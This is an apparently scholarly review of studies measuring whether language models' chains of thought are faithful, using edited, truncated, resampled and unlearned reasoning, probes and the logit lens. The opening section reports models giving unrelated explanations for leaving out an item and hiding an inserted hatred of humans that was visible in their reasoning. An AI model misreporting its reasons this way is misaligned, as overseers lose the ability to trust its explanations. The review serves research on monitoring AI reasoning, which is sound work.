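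The researchers then asked the models why they had left out the item. With the extreme sentences, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the inserted reason in 1.0% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. With the plausible sentences, the rates were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. The models often gave an unrelated explanation instead, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

Some of these rates may be too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question only when a model had left out the item, but it reports 30,000 replies, one for every list with an inserted sentence. DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 43.6% of its lists after a plausible sentence, so asking why it was missing would make no sense for those lists. If all the acknowledgements came from the other lists, the rate among them would be about 63%, not 35.3%.

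Like the earlier counts of acknowledged hints, these rates measure disclosure, not reliance. An overseer who relied on the later explanation would usually have missed the hatred of humans that was visible in the reasoning.

### Text the model would not have written

The main objection to all these experiments is that the altered text is unlike anything the model would write. Barez and colleagues raise this objection about edited chains, and it is especially strong when the text is a declaration of hatred for humans or a competition solution with no letters in it.

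This objection applies less to truncation, because the model wrote every remaining word. But the model would not normally have stopped there, and demanding an immediate answer may itself cause errors like those in Dalton's half-finished additions. Lanham and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the slightly lower accuracy with filler, since their model had probably seen few long rows of dots in training.

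One response is to use a model's own mistakes. In a separate experiment, Dalton collected complete chains from an early training stage of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and found ten problems on which the chain led to a wrong answer, although both the early and final models could solve the problem without a chain. When he gave them the faulty chains, the early model repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final model on seven. The early model had written the chains itself, so unfamiliar wording can't explain its errors.

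This is good evidence that natural reasoning can override an answer the model could otherwise have given, but it covers only ten easy additions. The chains stopped just before the final answer, and the wrong sum may already have appeared in the working. If so, the models could have copied it, as GPT-OSS-120B could copy "70".

Resampling is a more general response, and the subtitle of *Thought Branches* (2025) states that interpreting a model's reasoning requires it. In its basic form, the experimenter returns to the point just before a sentence and lets the model write the rest of the chain again, many times. Some of the new chains will continue with the same claim and others with something else. The experimenter then compares the answers:

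effect of a sentence = P(answer | earlier text, this sentence) − P(answer | earlier text, another sentence)

Suppose a model reasoning about the snack question writes that roasted peanuts are naturally sweet. The experimenter samples 100 new continuations from just before that sentence. In this invented example, the model makes the same claim next in 30 continuations and answers "peanuts" in 27 of them (90%). It answers "peanuts" in only seven of the other 70 (10%), so the sentence raises the probability of "peanuts" by 80 percentage points.

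The comparison is fair because every continuation starts from the same text and only random sampling determines the next sentence. The model generates all the alternatives itself, so each is something it might have written. The effect includes everything that follows from the sentence, such as a later step that builds on it, which is usually an advantage for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer.

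A single resampling can fail to show that a claim is important, because the model may leave the claim out at first and make it again a few sentences later. The answer would then stay the same even if it depended on the claim. *Thought Branches* measures the resilience of sentences with a repeated resampling method proposed by Senthooran Rajamanoharan. The experimenter resamples again whenever the claim returns, and so finds out how persistently it comes back.

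Resampling estimates how much a sentence matters among the chains that a model normally writes, while editing can show what the model would do with text from elsewhere, including text that someone has planted to mislead it. Resampling also works only if the continuations vary. If the model writes that raisins are sweet in all 100 continuations, the experimenter has no chains without the claim for comparison and has to edit the text instead.

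## Comparing reliance across tasks, difficulty and languages

Whether an edit changes the answer depends partly on what the model already knows about the question. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews earlier experiments and notes that models often reached the same conclusion even when the edited reasoning no longer made sense. Two studies from 2026 examined when this happens by making the same kinds of edit across different tasks and languages.

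### Errors that carry through

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, had a model solve a problem in steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. In the altered step, she buys 7 more and has 12. A final answer of 12 means the error carried through, while 8 means the model recovered, whether or not it pointed out the mistake.

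On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they made five kinds of text edits, including confidently asserting a wrong answer and negating a factual claim. They kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly in at least three steps. For Gemma, this left 7,691 of 11,390 questions. The table gives percentages.

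| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B, initial accuracy | Gemma-2-9B, error carried through | Llama-3.1-8B, initial accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, error carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 62.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 65.5 |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning when the task is harder for that model. On all three datasets, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed more of the errors, which fits this conclusion. But accuracy can't be the only factor, because Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard and Llama on GSM8K had similar accuracy but followed errors at very different rates (40.9% and 12.4%).

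The figure of 40.9% is probably too high. Two people labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations and found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong, usually because it had picked up a stray letter "A". In the randomly chosen part of this sample, the error carried through in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard cases according to the human labels, and in 11 according to the automatic ones. On MMLU the error carried through in 4 of 27 cases, so the sample is too small to confirm a difference between the two datasets.

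Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because the question format and the edits are the same. Errors carried through in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Across the 16 subjects for which the paper's table gives both figures, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of carried-through errors is about −0.96.

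### The effect of the kind of edit

GSM8K was both the easiest dataset and the only one with numerical edits, so comparing it with the other datasets mixes the effects of difficulty and edit type. Jia and Mu therefore tried text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. The table shows how often Gemma followed the error, in percent.

| Kind of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
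|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Text | 6.5 | 18.6 |

With numerical edits, the rate is 16 times as high on multistep arithmetic as on GSM8K, the easier task. But the GSM8K figure combines changed numbers (8.6%) with swapped operators (2.6%), while the multistep arithmetic figure seems to come from changed numbers alone. For changed numbers alone, the rate is about 7.5 times as high on multistep arithmetic, a difference of 56 percentage points. The size of the change made little difference, as adding 1 to a number in multistep arithmetic misled the model as often as doubling it and adding 3.

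Llama showed a similar contrast for numerical edits, with about 12% on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. The text edits on GSM8K did not work as a test for Llama, because in 97.7% of cases it treated the asserted answer as final and wrote nothing more.

Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation explained by their regression, and the kind of edit for 0.8%. This greatly understates the effect of the kind of edit on multistep arithmetic, where numerical edits carried through 46 percentage points more often than text edits. The regression includes only numerical edits for that task, which forms the hardest of its four difficulty levels, so it can't measure the difference. With text edits, Gemma followed fewer errors on multistep arithmetic than it did on average on MMLU, even though the regression ranks multistep arithmetic hardest.

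The kind of edit seems to matter when later steps need the altered information. A wrong intermediate result in a long calculation changes everything computed from it, but the model can ignore a sentence that asserts a wrong answer and keep calculating. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical edits misled Gemma slightly less often than text edits did.

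### What recovery from an error shows

Jia and Mu describe the reasoning on easy tasks as "decorative", because the model usually reaches the right answer whatever the altered step contains. They classify 94.5% of Gemma's GSM8K continuations as silent bypass, meaning the model recovered without engaging with the error. But a model that recovers may still have needed written reasoning. For example, after reading that the shopper bought 7 apples, it can write "5 + 3 = 8" and take its answer from that line, which still counts as silent bypass under the study's definition.

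The label also depends heavily on how a judge model interprets the continuation. When Jia and Mu gave the judge four sets of instructions, the share of recoveries it classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Their main results avoid this problem because they depend only on whether the error carried through. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test does not show how the model computes the answer internally, so a high recovery rate is not proof of implicit reasoning.

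A model recovering from an altered step can also rely on the correct steps before it, which remain in its input. Errors carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% halfway and 22.5% at three quarters. Models recovered more often from later errors despite having less room to redo the work, possibly because the earlier correct steps already contained most of what they needed.

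The third model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained specifically for reasoning. Errors carried through in only 5.1% of its cases on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. These rates didn't rise with its accuracy, which was higher on MMLU (52.4%) than on GSM8K (38.5%). Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning made the model more likely to check its work.

Alternatively, the model may have had a second copy of the solution. This model reasons in a separate thinking section before writing numbered steps, and the edits affected only the numbered steps. If the thinking section remained in the input, the model could take the correct answer from there. The filter on chain length also left only 1,603 continuations, with a different mix of questions.

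The study uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, so every carried-through error changes a right answer to a wrong one, and corrected answers can't cancel spoiled ones as they did in the flip test. But the study therefore doesn't measure how much models rely on their reasoning when their first answer is wrong, which is when an overseer would most want to know. This restriction excluded 42% of BIG-Bench Hard questions but only 14% of GSM8K questions.

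### The same questions in eight languages

Resck and colleagues varied the language of the question, using 1,347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and their professional translations into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Four of the eight subjects mainly require facts (such as world religions and clinical knowledge), and the other four mainly require reasoning (such as formal logic and college mathematics). They tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

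Under the proposed Reliance Hypothesis, a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer. Models have seen far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they should recall fewer facts in Yoruba and rely more on their written reasoning for knowledge questions. Reasoning questions should show no such trend, because the model has to work out the answer in any language.

The researchers edited the chains in four ways, adapting the tests of Lanham and colleagues. They kept only the first third, replaced the whole chain with dots, paraphrased most of it, or had another model replace one word with its opposite. They then put the original answer back and measured how much less probable it had become. The model wrote new text only after a paraphrase, so in the other three tests it could not redo the work in writing, the way Gemma could in Jia and Mu's test.

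On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake had a larger effect in languages with less text available. The average drop in log-probability grew by about 0.16 for each tenfold decrease in text. On reasoning questions, the drop was about the same regardless of the amount of text. The two kinds of question differed in the predicted direction in 11 of 12 combinations of edit and measure, and the difference was statistically significant in seven.

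The trend also appears in changed answers. When a model gave valid responses to a knowledge question in both English and Yoruba, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in nine. For reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40.

Introducing one wrong word leaves the rest of the chain in place, often including the conclusion. If the English answer stays the same, the model may have read it from the remaining text rather than recalled it. Replacing the whole chain with dots avoids this problem. This replacement lowered the log-probability of answers to knowledge questions more in languages with less text, although the other two measures showed no significant trend.

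The hypothesis does not fit every result. Keeping only the first third of the chain produced no significant trend on knowledge questions, and on reasoning questions it had a larger effect in languages with more available text. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) cut chains short and changed a number in the last sentence. Resck and colleagues cite it as evidence that, on mathematics problems, models rely more on their reasoning in other languages than in English. The hypothesis predicts no difference between languages on this kind of task, although the study did not relate reliance to the amount of text available in each language.

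### How often and how strongly

An average drop can be large because many answers move a little or because a few move a lot. Resck and colleagues separate these by writing reliance F, the drop in log-probability, as

average F ≈ P(F > 0.01) × average F among answers with F > 0.01

The first factor is how often the edit has an effect, and the second is how strong the effect is when it occurs. The threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a fall of about 1% in the answer's probability, for example from 0.90 to 0.89.

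On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The strength of the effect on those answers did not change significantly with the amount of text in a language, so the trend came from the number of answers affected. On reasoning questions, the mistake also affected more answers in languages with less text, but it affected each one less, so the average effect stayed flat. Resck and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge determines how many answers need the chain, but has little influence on how strongly each answer depends on it.

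Part of the gap between 4% and 35% may come from the threshold. If an edit halves the odds of the original answer, a probability of 95% falls to about 90%, which counts as an effect, but a probability of 99.9% falls only to 99.8%, which doesn't. Halving the odds never counts when the original probability is above 99%. Across all the questions, 93% of English answers and 63% of Yoruba answers were above that level. The remaining 7% and 37% are close to the shares that moved, 4% and 35%.

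An edit that disturbed the model equally in both languages could therefore appear to have an effect much more often in Yoruba. When Resck and colleagues analysed the average drop, they controlled for the probability of the answer, and the trend remained. Applying the same control to the rate, or measuring changes in log-odds, would show how much of the difference depends on the threshold.

### Confidence between and within languages

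If models rely on their chains when they lack knowledge, less confident answers should depend more on the chain. Resck and colleagues found this pattern when comparing languages, but not when comparing answers within a language. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the correlation between a language's average confidence and its average reliance was −0.97. Within each language, the correlation between the confidence of individual answers and their reliance was −0.01 on average. They call this a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend between groups disappears within them.

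Two hypothetical languages show how this can happen. In language A, the model's confidence ranges from 96% to 100%, and edits affect 5% of answers at every confidence level. In language B, confidence ranges from 85% to 95%, and edits affect 30% of answers at every level. Language B has lower confidence and higher reliance, but within either language, the model's confidence in an answer doesn't help predict whether an edit will affect it.

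Resck and colleagues argue that a cause at the level of the language, such as less training text, would produce this pattern. But their hypothesis is about whether the model can recall the answer to a particular question, which must also vary within a language. A model can probably recall some facts about world religions in Yoruba and not others. If confidence reflected this ability, their hypothesis would imply a correlation within languages too.

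Confidence may be a poor measure of recall here, because the researchers measured it after the model had written its chain. A model with no relevant knowledge can be almost certain of its answer after writing a paragraph in favour of it. A more direct test would measure the probability of the answer without a chain (the context-only baseline) and check whether, within the same language, reliance is higher on questions with a low baseline.

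Confidence also doesn't explain the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions. As the amount of text decreased, confidence fell at almost the same rate on both, but reliance increased only on knowledge questions. For one-word mistakes, adding the probability of the final answer to the regression did account for 87% of the trend on knowledge questions, although this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only eight languages.

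### Invalid outputs and stricter subsets

The Yoruba results come from a small and possibly unusual part of the data. The models produced both a chain and a readable answer for 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba. Aya did so for 4% of the Yoruba questions and Llama for 13%, so most of the valid responses came from Gemma and Qwen. The average weights each model equally on each subject, so a few responses from Aya can count as much as many from Qwen.

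The model that inserted the mistakes made a single substitution, as instructed, in only 67% of English chains and 49% to 61% of chains in the other languages. Some of its other edits rewrote or shortened the chain, mainly in Swahili and Bengali. These larger edits could make the answers in those languages look more dependent on the chain than they are.

Resck and colleagues repeated the analysis on stricter subsets of the data. The table shows how much the average log-probability drop changes for each tenfold increase in the amount of text, so a negative number means more reliance in languages with less text. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

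| Data | Knowledge questions | Difference between knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All valid responses | −0.16* | −0.17* |
| Correct answers only | −0.08 | −0.10* |
| Single-word edits only | −0.10* | −0.08 |
| At least 30 responses per model, subject and language | −0.08* | −0.04 |
| Gemma and Qwen only | −0.06* | −0.06 |

The trend on knowledge questions has the same direction in every subset and remains significant in all but one, although it shrinks by more than a third in each. The evidence for a contrast with reasoning questions is weaker, because the contrast loses significance in the last three subsets. This contrast is the hypothesis's more specific prediction, and without it, the results could also mean that models rely more on written text in languages they handle poorly, whatever the task.

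### Does reliance only track accuracy?

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) had already questioned whether measures like these capture anything beyond how well a model performs. The paper examined Lanham and colleagues' measure for comparing models of different sizes. Under that measure, an answer that stays the same without the chain of thought is a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

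Bentham and colleagues applied it to three families of openly available models: Llama 2, Pythia DPO, and FLAN-T5 together with FLAN-UL2. They found similar patterns of size, with larger models changing their answers less once they were capable enough. But some small models gave the same answer twice only because they favoured one letter, whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the measure by how often the model chose the same letter, without a chain, after they shuffled the answer options:

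normalised score = share of answers unchanged by the chain / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

Across models and tasks, accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation in the original measure but 74% of the variation in the normalised one. The researchers concluded that the normalised measure is too closely tied to accuracy to be a good test of faithfulness.

Three invented models answering questions with four options show why the normalised score follows accuracy so closely.

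| Invented model | Answers unchanged by the chain | Letters unchanged by shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses "A" | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 25% | 4 |

A model that is always right gives the same answer with and without a chain, and shuffling moves the correct answer to a new letter three times out of four, so its score is high whether or not it used the chain. Much of the correlation therefore follows from the arithmetic. This supports Bentham and colleagues' warning about the measure but is weak evidence about how capable models reason. The formula can't lower any score, because the share it divides by is never above 100%, so the drop in unfaithfulness they report for small models is presumably relative to the larger ones.

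The 2026 studies avoid this arithmetic to some extent because they corrupt the chain, and even a perfectly accurate model could follow a corrupted step. Jia and Mu also keep only questions that the model first answered correctly, and Resck and colleagues repeat their analysis on correct answers alone. But two equally correct answers can reflect very different amounts of knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is wrong three times for every time it is right. If every wrong answer is a failed guess and a is the model's accuracy, then

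share of correct answers that are lucky guesses = (1 − a) / 3a

By this rough estimate, about 3% of Gemma's correct answers in high-school psychology were lucky guesses, compared with 59% in college mathematics. In Resck and colleagues' data, accuracy among valid responses was 67% in English and 31% in Yoruba, which puts the estimated share of lucky guesses among correct answers at 16% in English and 74% in Yoruba. A correct guess may change after almost any disturbance, so replacing a word with a synonym would provide a control. If synonyms changed Yoruba answers nearly as often as antonyms did, the answers would be unstable and not especially responsive to the chain's meaning.

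The link with accuracy is a weaker objection if the scores measure only reliance. Bentham and colleagues themselves suggest that capable models may store the content of the reasoning steps in their parameters, so they don't need to write it out. This is close to the Reliance Hypothesis, which also predicts that accuracy and reliance will move in opposite directions. The objection is stronger when researchers call the score "faithfulness", as Resck and colleagues do, because a model can get a low score for an accurate chain that it didn't need.

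Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared a measure of reliance with human judgements of individual chains. The measure removes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A randomly chosen chain that people judged faithful scored higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Among chains with correct answers the figure was 33%, so the mismatch remained when correctness was held fixed.

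Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so it gets a low score. The model may rely more on a chain written to justify an answer chosen in advance. The human labels are an imperfect standard because the annotators could not observe how the model reached its answer and probably knew whether it was correct. In another test, which used no human labels, the measure again gave lower scores to ordinary solutions than to chains whose correct answer came from a hint they never mentioned. But the ordinary solutions were for problems the model had solved without help, and the hinted ones were for problems it had first got wrong, so this comparison also mixes faithfulness with difficulty.

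## Looking for the answer inside the model

If a model's answer stays the same after its chain of thought is edited, this shows only that the text made no difference to the answer. It doesn't show that the model reasoned implicitly, so several groups have looked for the answer in the model's internal activity.

### Probes and the logit lens

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If the lens gives "raisins" a high probability before the model has written anything about taste, the answer was available early.

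The lens needs no training, but it can miss information that an earlier layer stores in a different form from the last layer. Researchers can find such information with a probe, a small classifier they train on hidden states to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer. But a powerful probe may do some of the reasoning itself. Suppose the hidden states record that peanuts are salty and raisins are sweet, but the model hasn't compared them. The probe could learn to compare them and output "raisins" before the model has an answer. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, is less able to do this.

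### When the answer stops changing

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how early a model's preference for an answer becomes stable. At each token of a response to a yes-or-no question, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue with a "yes" verdict at that point. The model has committed at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% confidence), provided that the preference doesn't change again before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and the point where a program can read the verdict.

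The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had to decide whether four numbers had an even sum, or whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another. In the basic version, it wrote five lines and gave its answer in the last one.

| Task | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Mean position of verdict (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum | 96 | 100 | 43.1 | 17.4 |
| Even sum, reworded prompt | 96 | 100 | 53.8 | 19.7 |
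| Even sum, different verdict words | 96 | 100 | 41.3 | 17.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 64 | 84.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |

A lead of 17 tokens doesn't show that the model worked out the answer silently. If an earlier line of the response gives the sum as 24, that line already implies a "yes" verdict, and δ should settle there. Comparing the commitment point with the token where the sum appears would show how often this happens. In the comparison task, the model committed after only about five tokens, which leaves little room for written working. But a rough guess from the size of the numbers might be enough for 84% accuracy.

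The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. In the comparison task, the model also committed to eight of its ten wrong answers, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. The overall average of 31.1 tokens implies a lead of about 33 tokens for correct answers, so the model tended to commit later when it was wrong.

Since δ is computed from the model's output probabilities, it is a finer version of the truncation tests that gives a value at every token. For internal evidence, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict δ from hidden states. At layer 21 of 36, the predictions correlated with δ at 0.93 to 0.96 when the probe was trained and tested on the same version of the even-sum task. When the training data left out the reworded prompt, the correlation on that prompt fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. A probe trained on all three versions did well, so the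 hidden states contained the information under every prompt, but in a somewhat different form.

The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Steering shifted δ slightly, but rarely changed which answer the model favoured and did not reliably change the answer it wrote.

### Comparing the lens with the written steps

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on full chains of thought from nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After each step, they recorded whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two results matched on an average of 61.9% of steps across the models and seven benchmarks.

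They sorted the disagreements into five overlapping categories. The largest, "confabulated steps", accounts for 58.0% of the classifications and covers cases where the lens reading hardly changes. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after it has settled on an answer.

The lens reading is an imperfect sign that a model has decided on an answer. It tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one appears undecided. It can also miss a correct answer, as one published example shows. Qwen2.5-14B derived the minimum value of an expression and wrote that the expression was at least 16, but the lens gave 16 a probability of zero. The probability rose to 1 only at the next step, when the model stated the minimum outright. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect readiness to write the answer rather than knowledge of the solution.

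The text and the lens also disagreed in the opposite direction on MMLU-Pro, where the text tended to contain the correct answer before the lens detected it. The paper describes this as consistent with early retrieval of the answer, but by its definition of the timing gap, the internal signal came later than the text.

To test whether the confabulated steps did anything, the researchers checked 314 chains and found that the favoured answer never changed during such a step. This is weak evidence, because they had selected those steps because their readings were stable. In a better test, they replaced the text of one step with text from another question's chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points when they replaced a confabulated step, which is within the margin of error, and by about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. The lens therefore helped identify text that the model could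 do without, although most other single steps mattered little too.

Detecting the correct answer inside a model early doesn't prove that the model has finished reasoning. On ProsQA, a planning task, the models got almost no answers right without a chain and more than 94% right with one. Yet the lens often detected the correct answer long before it appeared in the text, in one example after the first of more than 30 steps. If the model already had the answer at that point, it is hard to see why its accuracy depended so heavily on the chain.

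### Removing the answer's direction

Li and colleagues also examined where in the model the answer appears. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens gave the correct answer a probability 8 to 125 times as high in the last layer they examined as in the first. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, the ratio reached 65,600 on MATH-500 but was below 1 on MMLU-Pro. The very large ratios partly reflect tiny starting probabilities. For example, a rise from 0.001% to 65.6% would give a ratio of 65,600.

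Most of the rise usually came in the final layers, but this doesn't prove that the model reached its answer late. On about 24% of steps, Patchscopes, another method of decoding hidden states, found the correct answer when the lens did not.

To test whether the signal affected the output, the researchers altered the hidden state h at one layer:

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Here d is the direction that the model's final conversion associates with the correct answer's token, scaled to length 1. With α = 1, the formula removes the state's component along d. With α = 10, it reverses that component and makes it nine times as large. The researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most.

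The table gives the percentage of answers that switched between right and wrong. Depth is the position of the altered layer in the stack. Each row covers 60 questions for the 7B models and 20 for the 32B models.

| Model and task | 50% depth | 75% depth | 86% depth | 93–97% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 7 | 7 | 23 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
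| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, MATH-500 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ProsQA | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, ProsQA | 38 | 25 | 27 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ProsQA | 15 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, ProsQA | 10 | 25 | 55 | 30 |

On GPQA-Diamond, no model changed more than 10% of its answers. The largest effect was 55%, or 11 of 20 questions. It came in the model's late layers, but the same model's largest effect on MATH-500 came halfway through the layers, so the location of the answer varies by task.

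These changes show that the direction affects the output, but the model may have lost only the ability to write the answer. In one example, the altered model wrote normal sentences but shortened the invented words "impus" and "wumpus" to "impu" and "wumpu". In others, it wrote only repeated fragments of the answer. Either fault would make the model fail even if it had reasoned correctly. Removing random directions at the same strengths would show how many of the switches came from general damage.

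### Predicting whether an error carries through

Jia and Mu trained probes to predict a model's behaviour instead of its answer. When they corrupted a step in Gemma-2-9B's chain of thought, the model either followed the error, recovered silently or pointed out the mistake. The probes used hidden states from around the corrupted step. The best probe, at layer 28 of 42, predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow the error. Predicting which of the three outcomes would occur was harder, and accuracy fell to 75.3%. Always choosing the most common outcome would give about 67%.

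The three-outcome probe's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers labelled the outcomes. They first used keywords, counting "wait" or "actually" as a sign that the model had corrected itself. On MMLU, some of the inserted text contained these words, so the rule counted corrections that the model had not made. With these labels, the probe reached 99.9%, probably in part by detecting the kind of edit. When a judge model supplied the labels instead, accuracy on the same hidden states was 75.0%.

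A probe could also do fairly well by recognising the dataset, because errors carry through more often on harder tasks. People labelled 198 continuations, and the probe for silent recovery matched their labels 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a baseline that always predicted silent recovery. On MMLU alone, the probe beat the baseline by 21 points, which suggests it detected more than the dataset. It only equalled the baseline on GSM8K and did 6 points worse on BIG-Bench Hard. The logit lens gave nearly identical readings whether the model recovered or followed the error.

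Jia and Mu then tried to change the behaviour by steering along a direction that a linear probe had associated with following errors. In the main test, none of the continuations that had silently recovered turned into errors at any of 11 steering strengths. Of those that had followed the error, 87.9% to 97.0% still did, about the same as with a random direction. The full set of 11,556 steered continuations showed no effect at any layer or strength.

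Steering along eight directions at once had more effect. At the strongest setting, it changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error. This was the best result from many combinations of settings, so it may overstate how well the method works.

### Why readable information may go unused

A hidden state contains much more than the model needs for its next decision. After the snack question, for example, it may record that the speaker mentioned peanuts before raisins. A probe could detect this order reliably even if it had no effect on the answer. The signal in Jia and Mu's experiment may similarly reflect the question's difficulty. Difficulty would predict that the model will follow an error, but changing the internal record of it might not help the model solve the problem.

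Steering can also fail when the model does use the information. The model may use it through a combination of states that adding a single vector doesn't reproduce, or later layers may undo the change. To show that the model uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to alter that information specifically and see the expected change in the answer, because a change that only disrupts the answer is weaker evidence.

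### Making the model unlearn a step

If an experimenter deletes "raisins are sweet" from a model's chain of thought, the model can still recall the fact and choose raisins. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the knowledge from the model itself.

The model first writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to assign lower probability to its main words. They update only weights thought to store facts, and add a second training objective that keeps the model's behaviour on other text close to the original. Each altered copy then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

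They tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of questions on which the answer changed, first for unlearning and then for Lanham and colleagues' test, which adds a mistake to the written chain.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
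| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

Unlearning changed more answers than editing the text did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues conclude that editing the text may underestimate faithfulness. For example, adding a mistake left Llama-3-8B's answer unchanged on most ARC-Challenge questions, but unlearning a sentence from its chain of thought changed the answer on about 40% of them.

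Part of the difference may come from the unlearning test having more chances to change the answer. Each chain had about five sentences, and it was enough for the answer to change after unlearning any one of them. The paper describes the comparison test as adding a mistake to a single step.

Unlearning also had side effects, although general accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points. For Mistral on the sports questions, unlearning one sentence changed 5.2% of answers to other questions in the dataset. If these changes were independent, five attempts would change an answer at least once about 23% of the time (1 − 0.948⁵), roughly half the reported 45.3%. This estimate is probably too high, because the same uncertain answers would tend to change each time, and some of the other questions may have depended on the unlearned fact.

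The researchers report a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly they had unlearned the steps and how often the answer changed. They interpret this as evidence that the chains are generally faithful, but the same pattern could appear if more thorough unlearning also did more damage to the model. The result may also depend on sentences that state the answer, since training a model to avoid "the answer is raisins" may stop it from choosing raisins without removing what it has learned about how they taste. Repeating the test without these sentences would show how much of the effect depends on them.

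GPT-4o-mini judged that, after unlearning, the models' new chains argued for a different answer in 67% to 94% of the cases it examined, which is some evidence that unlearning changed more than which option the models chose. How much a sentence mattered to a model was only weakly related to how convincing people found it. Across 100 sentences, the drop in the original answer's probability after unlearning a sentence had a correlation of 0.15 with human ratings of how well that sentence supported the answer.

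This test uses the chain to decide what to remove, but the altered model answers without seeing the chain, so the test does not measure reliance on the written text. A positive result suggests that the model uses the same information implicitly. The test excludes every question on which writing a chain changed the model's answer, because only matching answers can reasonably be assumed to come from the same reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava kept this restriction when they applied the test to questions with hints.

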